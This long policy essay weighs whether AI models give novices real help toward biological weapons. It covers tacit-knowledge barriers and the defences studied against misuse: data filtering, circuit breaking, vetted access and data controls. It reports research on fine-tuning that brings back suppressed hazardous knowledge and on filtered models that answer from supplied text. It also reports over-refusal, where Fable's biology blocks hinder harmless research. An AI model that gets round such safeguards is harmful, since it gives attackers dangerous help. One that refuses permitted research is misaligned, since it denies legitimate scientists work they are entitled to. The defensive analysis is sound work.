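Biology is the disputed case. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists about how their programmes worked. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that most biological equipment has ordinary uses and is sold openly, so no scarce input limits biological weapons the way fissile material limits nuclear weapons. She thinks the main obstacle is skill, and that even leading civilian biologists lack the skills that weapons work requires.

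### Skill that nobody has written down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a definition by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Much of the argument about AI depends on whether this knowledge can be written down, because a model might learn to supply what nobody has bothered to record but has no text from which to learn what cannot be put into words.

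The sociologist Harry Collins draws the same distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on bioweapons, summarises it. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually need direct contact to notice that it exists. The second kind depends on unconscious habit or is too complex to describe, and it passes only between people who work together for a long time.

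In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells one of Collins's cases, about measuring the quality of sapphire. Soviet scientists reported values so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed that he used oil from his own skin to grease the thread that held the sapphire. Even after learning the technique and knowing that it worked, the British team needed about a year of practice to match his results.

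Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, found something similar when she examined an experiment from about 2002 in which researchers synthesised a virus. The experiment depended heavily on one low-tech step that universities teach openly. A visiting researcher spent a year in the laboratory learning that step and succeeded there, but could not repeat it when he went home to Belgium.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that this kind of skill is specific to the organism. Experience with one bacterium helps little with another, so a group that switches after a failure starts almost from scratch. If she is right, the bench skill that research ability depends on does not transfer even within biology, though research ability itself may transfer from one science to the next.

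### Copying something that already works

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building nuclear weapons depends on hands-on skill. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted the bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer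 than the Americans had taken to create it. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain all of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

The Soviet biological programme is a cleaner comparison because both sides of the transfer belonged to the same state. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea, one institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent another institute a sample and 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years and failed. It then asked the weapon's developers for help, and even with them on site the work took three more years. The resulting weapon differed from the original because the staff had to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and surroundings.

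New facilities had similar trouble. Vector, a Soviet centre founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists to train them, but its staff still spent about five years learning the work. Veterans of the American programme, which started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it needed about two decades. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough.

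Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme can have the right information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organise the work. Secrecy makes that harder. A covert programme has to keep its people apart, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has already solved the problem. Its leaders also tend to promote people they trust over competent ones, as when South Africa's programme had a dentist running one of its facilities.

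If professionals could not reproduce a weapon from 400 pages written by the people who had made it, a novice with a chatbot looks unlikely to do better. But the Soviet Union eventually succeeded, at least by some standards. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines success. She dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, but Hymans thinks an accidental leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. The need for tacit knowledge delayed a weapon that met military requirements, and a group that only wanted to kill people would not have to meet them.

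### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, tried to make biological weapons both before and while it developed nerve agents. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral study in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and none appears to have harmed anyone.

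Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed cult members in prison. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the second edition of their findings. When the first edition came out, Danzig said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), but the cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses. Danzig said that for chemical weapons, by contrast, a suitably trained person can follow a recipe. Aum did make a nerve agent, so the tacit-knowledge argument is weaker for chemistry than for biology.

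Organisational problems also contributed to the cult's failure. Its leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. The police were remarkably slow to pursue the group, but it still shelved its weapons work several times because it feared raids. It also lost practical knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

Bleek thinks so many things went wrong that fixing any one of them would probably have left the cult stuck at the next. He also thinks bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group may be less inept. A competent adviser would have noticed some of the bungling, such as pressing on with later stages when nothing showed that the earlier ones had worked. Money and degrees clearly did not make up for missing skill, but this case does not show how much good advice would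 have changed.

### When the user cannot judge the advice

In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a user who needs a model's help will not know when the model is wrong. The same article reports tests by Anthropic in which experts with doctorates wrote virology protocols faster and better with its models than with the internet alone, but every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to elaborate on experts' unworkable ideas when they should have suggested dropping them.

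Her older argument, according to George Mason University's summary (2024) of the podcast interview, is that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Libya bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a black-market network, but they stayed in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. A language model is much easier to operate than a centrifuge, though, and a user can ask it to explain its output. The comparison works better for specialised design software, whose output a novice could not interpret, than for a chatbot.

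### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on the limited information a model has. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they point out that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something harmful, looks like any other email. The harmful part is in a link or attachment that the model has no access to, so a model that always refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any email.

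Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, working with living cells and causing harm with the result. The only way to guarantee that a model never helps would be for it to refuse all bioengineering requests. They therefore want the main defences downstream of the model, where attackers have to act. Email scanners already do this for phishing, and the equivalents in biology would include controls at suppliers and laboratories.

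The people who make this case think developers should keep testing models. They want testers to find out what attackers can now do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it cannot fix. They also accept that a company can monitor how customers use a model it hosts. Hundreds of queries from one account reveal far more about the user's purpose than a single query does.

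This argument is strongest against a threshold on general research ability, because a question about experimental design reveals even less about the asker's purpose than a question about a virus. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, it was absurd to think anyone would accept a model that refused to help with most of a science. Anthropic has since come close to that with the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5.2, which have hindered harmless research as they predicted. But people who apply for the less restricted Mythos tell the developer who they are and why they are asking, which is the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, takes this middle position, with some safeguards in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it.

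### What models can coach

A user can describe a failed experiment to a model and ask what went wrong, which isn't possible with 400 pages of documentation. In the Soviet case, the second institute made progress only once the weapon's developers were there to answer questions and show their methods. A model could do part of what the developers did if enough of the relevant skill exists in writing.

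SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. This is good evidence that models have picked up some practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, but much weaker evidence that they can pass it on. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, about half of what the models scored alone.

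It is less certain whether models can coach novices through images. In an interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture the skill of looking at a dish of cells and judging whether they are healthy, and she thought the work would always need a person somewhere. Models can now interpret photographs, but it is unclear whether a novice can act on those interpretations. In the first randomised trial of novices at the bench, models brought no significant gain, yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This suggests that people can learn some practical skills without a teacher in the room.

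The claim that robots will replace hands-on skill is mostly a forecast. Skilled people worked alongside both Coscientist and Molecule.one's robots, and neither project involved a novice or a living pathogen. A malicious user would also need access to an automated laboratory or a commercial one that does experiments for clients, and the staff there could refuse the work.

AI might weaken the organisational barrier too. If a model did the work of several specialists, a covert group would need to recruit, trust and keep apart fewer people. This is also a forecast, and little research exists to check it against. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations focus on.

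### A result that would count against the view

A controlled trial could provide strong evidence against this view. Researchers would randomly give novices either a current model or only the internet, and ask them to complete a full sequence of harmless laboratory tasks. If one in three succeeded with the model and one in twenty without it, the result would show that better advice can make a large difference at the bench. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the first trial, planned to report a follow-up later in 2026. Four frontier models with stronger biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the first result.

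Even a large gain could be disputed, because researchers have to use harmless stand-ins. Making the components of a real weapon to measure uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Defenders of the view could reply that dangerous organisms are harder to handle, or that the novices would have failed later, over materials or delivery. They could say something similar after any result, so they ought to say in advance how large a gain would change their minds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. She wants analysts to estimate whether a new technology adds nothing, half a percent or 10%, and she agrees that 10% would be a lot.

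## The case for restricting hazardous knowledge and vetting users

One can accept that AI models make weapons easier to build and still oppose any limit on their research ability. On this view, skill at designing experiments and reading papers is too valuable to medicine and other sciences to hold back, and nearly everyone who uses it means no harm. But a weapons project also needs particular dangerous facts that few legitimate users ever need, so developers should keep those facts out of their models, and scientists should stop posting the most dangerous data openly. Companies should also limit their strongest biology tools to vetted users, an arrangement they call trusted access.

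A company can vet users only while it runs the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Deep Ignorance* that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Any protection in an open model has to survive in the weights themselves, so proponents of restriction rely on filtering training data for open models and can add vetting for closed ones.

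### Filtering the training data

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from its main training data. These safeguards tend to suppress hazardous knowledge without removing it, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model that had never read the hazardous material would be harder to retrain in this way. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text).

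Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, screened the flagged documents and removed those it classed as hazardous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Even the full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

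The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version that presents each option to the model separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

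| Training data | Multiple choice | Harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only, both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of the test, the strictest filter reduced the model's score to chance. On ordinary multiple choice, the same model still scored 10.4 points above chance, more than half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead, perhaps because a model can learn tricks for that format without knowing the biology. Filtering barely affected the average score on general tests of broad knowledge, common sense and reading.

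That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The models were small, the team did not intend them to compete with the best models of their size, and none of the four tests involves planning an experiment. A frontier model might lose some research ability if its developer removed a twelfth of its training data, much of it scientific, and this experiment could not have detected the loss.

The evidence on retraining is better. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. They concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands, but they think good data would be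 harder to get. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those were only harmless stand-ins for hazardous material.

Filtering does not work for everything. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, research skill should also survive filtering, since a model can learn to reason about experiments from papers in any science. Developers could then remove hazardous biology from a model and keep its research ability, as the case for restriction requires. The team tested only biology, and filtering is less help against cyberattacks, which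 depend heavily on coding skill and where defenders need the same facts as attackers.

### Controls on the data itself

A developer can filter its own training set, but it can't stop other people from training a model on published research. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that third parties can add data that a developer left out of its model if that data is still on the web.

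More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting in California, where scientists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* later proposed five biosecurity data levels, which sort pathogen data by how much it could add to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. The earlier endorsement covered the principle of data controls but not these levels. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a *Science* article that develops the proposal, has four authors who joined the original call.

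The Science article proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data, leave almost everything else open, and review the restrictions regularly. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should still get the data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also said there is no expert-backed guidance yet on which data is risky. Some developers therefore make their best guess and voluntarily leave viral data out of training.

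*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, describes a situation the scheme would struggle to handle, though its author admires the scheme. Early in an outbreak, data on the new pathogen may look dangerous enough to restrict just when vaccine developers around the world need it most. An emergency exemption would help, but officials would have to agree on it beforehand, because even a week spent checking credentials could matter.

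### Who gets the strongest tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, proposed similar tiers for specialised biological software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Under this framework, the riskier the tool, the more its provider should find out about a user before granting access. A tool that only predicts which proteins interact, for example, would need hardly any checks. NTI adds that a provider that knows its users can also oversee what they do with the tool.

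AI companies now run programmes of this kind for general models too. OpenAI deals with organisations rather than private individuals. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and employer, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI has a second programme for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, applicants must show a clear public benefit, limit use to staff with an approved need, and pass a check of government identity documents. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* opens applications to business customers and to academic laboratories at American universities, so university laboratories elsewhere may find it harder to get access.

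Anthropic also vets organisations through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) is vaguer. It offers "trusted researchers" the company's latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures, but gives no criteria for trust. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that governments and biosecurity partners will also get wider access.

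Approved users get different access at different companies. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI promises a less restricted version of its ordinary services and admits that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. At launch, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own tests. The change mainly helped people with health and classroom questions. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

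Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, the public model, scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users, scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap suggests that a company can block hazardous biology and leave nearly all other research help in place. However, the test may contain very little of the biology that Fable blocks, and a toxicologist would notice a much larger difference.

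By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and the models' responses for 30 days to check for misuse. It is also building a system that would run automated checks inside a customer's own storage, for organisations that cannot let data leave. OpenAI leaves much of the monitoring to its customers, asking them to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its discretion. Google DeepMind lists monitoring as one of four steps in its safety process but does not describe it. All these checks are better at confirming that an institution is real than at detecting an employee's intentions, so a trained scientist with a respectable job could pass them.

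### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Vetting also lets a company give defenders more access than it gives the public. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab intended to do this on a national scale. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the lab will get £100 million from a £165 million programme, and the other £65 million will go to surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens.

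The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* carries what appears to be the government's description of the lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing power and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, along with access to its models and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models, but has not firmly committed to providing it.

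The companies' £200 million is twice what the government is giving the lab, but most or all of it is credit for their own products, at prices they presumably set. The lab has yet to produce results, but it shows that a government and two leading developers are willing to act on the idea that defenders should have better models than everyone else.

### When a model can look things up

Filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this weakness in their own filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers on hazardous-proxy biology and had a language model write a question about each one. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

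A second method, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It changes a model after training to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the passage contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood everything the team tried. Circuit breaking also gives up some of what people who hold this view want to preserve, because it works by making the model worse at reading part of the scientific literature.

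The test required little of the models because each abstract contained the answer. A stronger model with a search tool could find the papers itself, compare them and draw a conclusion that none of them states, much as Swanson did with fish oil. Coscientist learned to operate a machine newer than its training data by reading the documentation. If models can do research well without already having the relevant knowledge, which experiments can check, then filtering protects least in the models with the most research ability and the best access to search, which are also the models that cause the most concern.

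O'Brien and colleagues answer that if the dangerous text can be found with a search, the user could find it too, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing when the user is a novice who would not know which papers to look for or how to combine them, which was Götting's point about search engines.

The case is stronger when restricting knowledge is combined with vetting users. Suppose a project depends on ten facts, nine of them in published papers and one in a controlled database. Filtering removes all ten from the model's memory. A model with a search tool can get nine of them back, but it can't get the tenth unless somebody grants access to the database. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to hazardous reference material only when the model is working for a trusted user. Filtering would then matter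 less than controlling access to the database.

Restricting access to data works only if the data is not already public, so it protects new findings much better than old ones and does little about threats that scientists described in print decades ago. It also assumes that a model can't work out the missing fact. Reasoning alone often won't reveal how an experiment turned out, and an attacker without the data might have to repeat the work in a laboratory. But the Frontier Model Forum already lists the ability to predict the results of unpublished experiments among the warning signs it wants developers to look for, and restricting data protects less as models get better at this.

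## Can scientific reasoning be measured apart from stored knowledge?

A threshold on research ability needs a test that measures how well a model reasons, not how much science it has memorised. Developers who filter hazardous facts out of training data also need such a test, to check that the model can still reason afterwards. Ordinary science questions don't separate reasoning from recall. To calculate the pressure of a gas, for example, a model has to recall a law and then apply it, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the training data may have included the same question or a close copy.

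Since 2025, several research teams have tried to measure scientific reasoning separately from stored knowledge. Some classify existing questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require, and others build new tests that hold one of the two constant.

### Sorting and rating questions

The easiest approach is to sort existing questions. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 sets of biomedical questions in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. A question about which gene regulates a step in tooth formation counts as knowledge, while one that asks for a diagnosis from a newborn's symptoms and scans counts as reasoning. The team trained a small language model on questions labelled by experts, then used it to label the rest. It classed only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

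Models did worse on the reasoning-heavy third of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 77.0% of the knowledge-heavy questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, scored 44.8% on the reasoning-heavy questions and 56.9% on the knowledge-heavy ones.

The labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. On 100 questions held back from training, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert did so 79% of the time. But a formula using only each question's word count reached 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier may therefore depend heavily on length, and long questions can be harder for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Diagnosing the newborn also takes knowledge of several heart conditions, so a model could fail that question because it lacks that knowledge. *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical dataset with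 a similar automatic sort, reports that a manual review found 72 clear errors in 858 labels, or 8.4%. That error rate is reassuring, but it can't show that the two categories correspond to two abilities.

A training experiment by Thapa and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the knowledge and reasoning categories measure separate abilities. The team took a model it had already trained on medical questions and trained it further on 7,627 difficult ones, rewarding correct answers. When the extra questions were reasoning-heavy, the model's knowledge score rose by 3.1 points and its reasoning score by only 1.9. Equally difficult knowledge-heavy questions gave almost the same result, with gains of 2.2 and 1.6 points. If the categories measured separate abilities, the choice of questions should have mattered more. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the knowledge-heavy set included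 any question that the classifier rated less than 75% likely to need reasoning.

In another test, the same team started each model's answer with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. This comes closer to research, since giving up a mistaken first idea is a large part of testing hypotheses. The average score of MedReason, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's barely changed, from 74.4% to 74.3%. Missing facts can't explain MedReason's drop, because it had the same stored knowledge with and without the wrong guess. But a little practice with wrong guesses during training removed most of the weakness in another small model, so the test may partly measure familiarity with its format.

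Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the two categories with graded ratings. They wrote 18 scales that rate what a question demands, each from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and forming abstractions, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

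To find a model's level on one scale, the team takes the questions that are rated no higher on any other scale and finds the rating at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds of harder questions would lower the model's average score but leave this level about the same, so the level is a better basis for a threshold than a percentage score.

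Across 15 models, knowledge levels depended mostly on model size, while logical and quantitative reasoning levels were higher in models that work through a problem at length before answering. This is the best evidence so far that knowledge and reasoning can vary separately. The ratings also predicted which questions a model would get right, and did so more accurately than rival methods on unfamiliar benchmarks, so they reflect real properties of the questions. The work appeared in Nature in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. *Scales++* (2025) reuses most of the scales to pick smaller sets of test questions.

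The researchers chose the scales beforehand, so the scales don't prove that a model's abilities divide along these lines. The *ADELE technical blog* defends this choice as an alternative to extracting hidden factors from scores, which tends to give different factors whenever new models are added. None of the 18 scales covers experimental design, and the closest to hypothesis generation is probably the one for building new concepts and drawing analogies. Two pairs of scales had correlations above 0.8, and both included that scale, so the research skill that matters most for novel threats may also be the hardest to isolate.

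### Matched problems

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to vary only the knowledge a problem requires while holding the reasoning fixed. Their test, IsoSci, consists of isomorphic pairs of problems from different sciences. The problems in each pair have the same type of structure but require no knowledge in common. Replacing each fact in one solution with its counterpart must produce the other solution.

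Their main example pairs a physics problem with a chemistry problem. The physics problem gives the amount, temperature and volume of a gas and asks for its pressure. The solver recalls the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, and puts in the numbers to get about 1 atmosphere. The chemistry problem gives the concentration of a weak acid and a constant for how readily the acid splits apart, and asks for the pH. The solver recalls that pH = −log √(KₐC) and puts in the numbers to get about 2.9. The team argues that a model that solves only one of these must lack the knowledge for the other, because it has already shown that it can do the reasoning.

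The finished test has 144 problem pairs from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The team gave them to five pairs of models, each consisting of one version that reasons at length and one that answers more directly. In two of the five, both versions were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. A gain is a problem that the reasoning version solves and the direct version misses. If reasoning had improved in general, the team expected gains on both members of a problem pair, so it calculated how often they appeared on only one:

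p_know = (gains on exactly one member) ÷ (all pairs with a gain) = 63 ÷ 69 = 91.3%

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts and does little to improve the logic they apply afterwards. The ratio doesn't support this, because chance alone would produce a higher ratio.

Five model pairs attempting 288 problems each had 1,440 opportunities for a gain, and gains occurred on 75 of them (63 alone and 6 × 2 together), a rate of 5.2%. If gains fell at random at that rate, with no connection between the two problems in a pair, about 97% of the problem pairs with any gain would have it on one problem only, and about 2 of the 720 results would be double gains. There were actually 6 double gains. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so we calculated the chance figures in the table from its counts. The second row uses only valid answers, which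 the paper gives for three of the five model pairs.

| Answers counted | Problems with a gain | p_know observed | p_know by chance | Double gains observed | Double gains by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five model pairs | 75 of 1,440 | 91.3% | 97.3% | 6 | 2.0 |
| Three model pairs, valid answers only | 38 of 758 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 2 | about 1 |

The extra double gains suggest that the two problems in a pair have something in common, but it may not be reasoning. A gain is possible only on a problem that the direct version misses. If both problems are equally hard, the direct version will tend to miss both or neither, so gains will also tend to occur together. The numbers are also tiny, and all six double gains came from two of the model pairs.

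The team calls the ratio an upper bound on how far gains depend on knowledge, since better reasoning may help only with the harder problem in a pair. The bound is very loose. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems with its reasoning mode off. If turning the mode on let it solve every problem, and its earlier successes were spread independently, about 77% of the pairs with a gain would show it on only one problem, because the model had already solved the other. Most of the improvement would then appear to come from knowledge, even though the model reasoned perfectly.

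Reasoning also brought hardly any improvement. With the reasoning mode on, Gemini gained 8 problems and lost 9, while Qwen3-32B gained 21 and lost 20. Each model attempted each problem only once, so these nearly equal gains and losses look more like ordinary variation between attempts than the effect of a new skill. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, gained 16 problems over GPT-4o-mini and lost 87. Yet it beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a developer who judged reasoning by only one of these tests would have ranked the two models differently depending on the test.

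The pairs don't always match, either. One of the paper's examples pairs a physics problem about water in a pipe with a chemistry problem about gas passing through a membrane. The physics problem gives diameters, which the solver has to square, while the chemistry problem gives areas directly. Another example asks for the probability that an average falls within a certain range. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both problems, but the correct answer to the chemistry one is about 0.88, so a model that solved both would be marked wrong on chemistry. Both problems also depend on the same theorem in statistics, which breaks the rule against shared knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems and three language models checked them. Two people with doctoral-level training then reviewed a sample and rejected about 6% of the pairs that the models had accepted.

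Matched problems could still work, because these faults are specific to this version of the test and its ratio. A better version would use several attempts at each problem, count only the pairs on which the direct version fails both members, and compare the result with chance. It would also need current models, since the ones tested here were small or already old by 2026, and none was a leading model of that year. The problems take only three to five steps, and Abdaljalil and colleagues exclude hypothesis generation and long derivations from their claims.

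### Supplying the facts

A tester can also give every model the facts and see what differences remain. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for this called KRUX. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, first works through a science question. A second run of the model extracts the general facts from that working and leaves out anything specific to the question or its answer. A weaker model then receives the facts, followed by the question. If it improves, it had lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it. Errors that remain suggest a problem with reasoning.

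The weaker models were Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama, with 8 billion. The team tested each model before and after training it on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems, which contain almost no science. The table gives their scores on GPQA.

| Model | With facts from its own working | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, after maths training | 39.5% | 53.5% |
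| Llama, original | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, after maths training | 36.2% | 53.8% |

Giving models facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised every model's score by at least 13 points. When models had the same facts, maths training still added 6.3 points for Qwen and 10.2 for Llama. This gain is a reasonable estimate of what better reasoning contributes, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that extended reasoning only retrieves facts.

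On LabBench, a set of biology research questions, the difference almost disappeared for Qwen. When given DeepSeek-R1's facts, the original model scored 41.4% and the maths-trained one 41.2%. Llama gained 3.3 points. Li and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped more on questions that involve mathematics than on others. A "scientific reasoning" score that relies heavily on physics and chemistry calculations may therefore be a poor measure of skill in biology, where most of the weapons thresholds apply.

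KRUX also shows how closely reasoning and recall are connected. When the team tested Qwen on the facts in the maths-trained model's working, the original model answered 72.3% correctly and the maths-trained version 73.0%, so the training had added almost no knowledge. On another set of science questions, the original model scored 63.7% when given those facts and 59.0% when given facts from its own working. The maths-trained model was better at recalling useful facts that both versions had stored. IsoSci's conclusion may therefore be partly right, even though its ratio can't establish it. Improving a model's reasoning also gives it better access to whatever hazardous knowledge remains in it.

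This makes the gains from supplied facts harder to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's list might give a model facts it lacked or might just remind it of the relevant ones. The list also narrows the search because the relevant facts have already been selected. In real research, selecting them is much of the work of reviewing literature, so a model given the list has had part of the research done for it. A fairer test would mix the relevant facts with many plausible but irrelevant ones.

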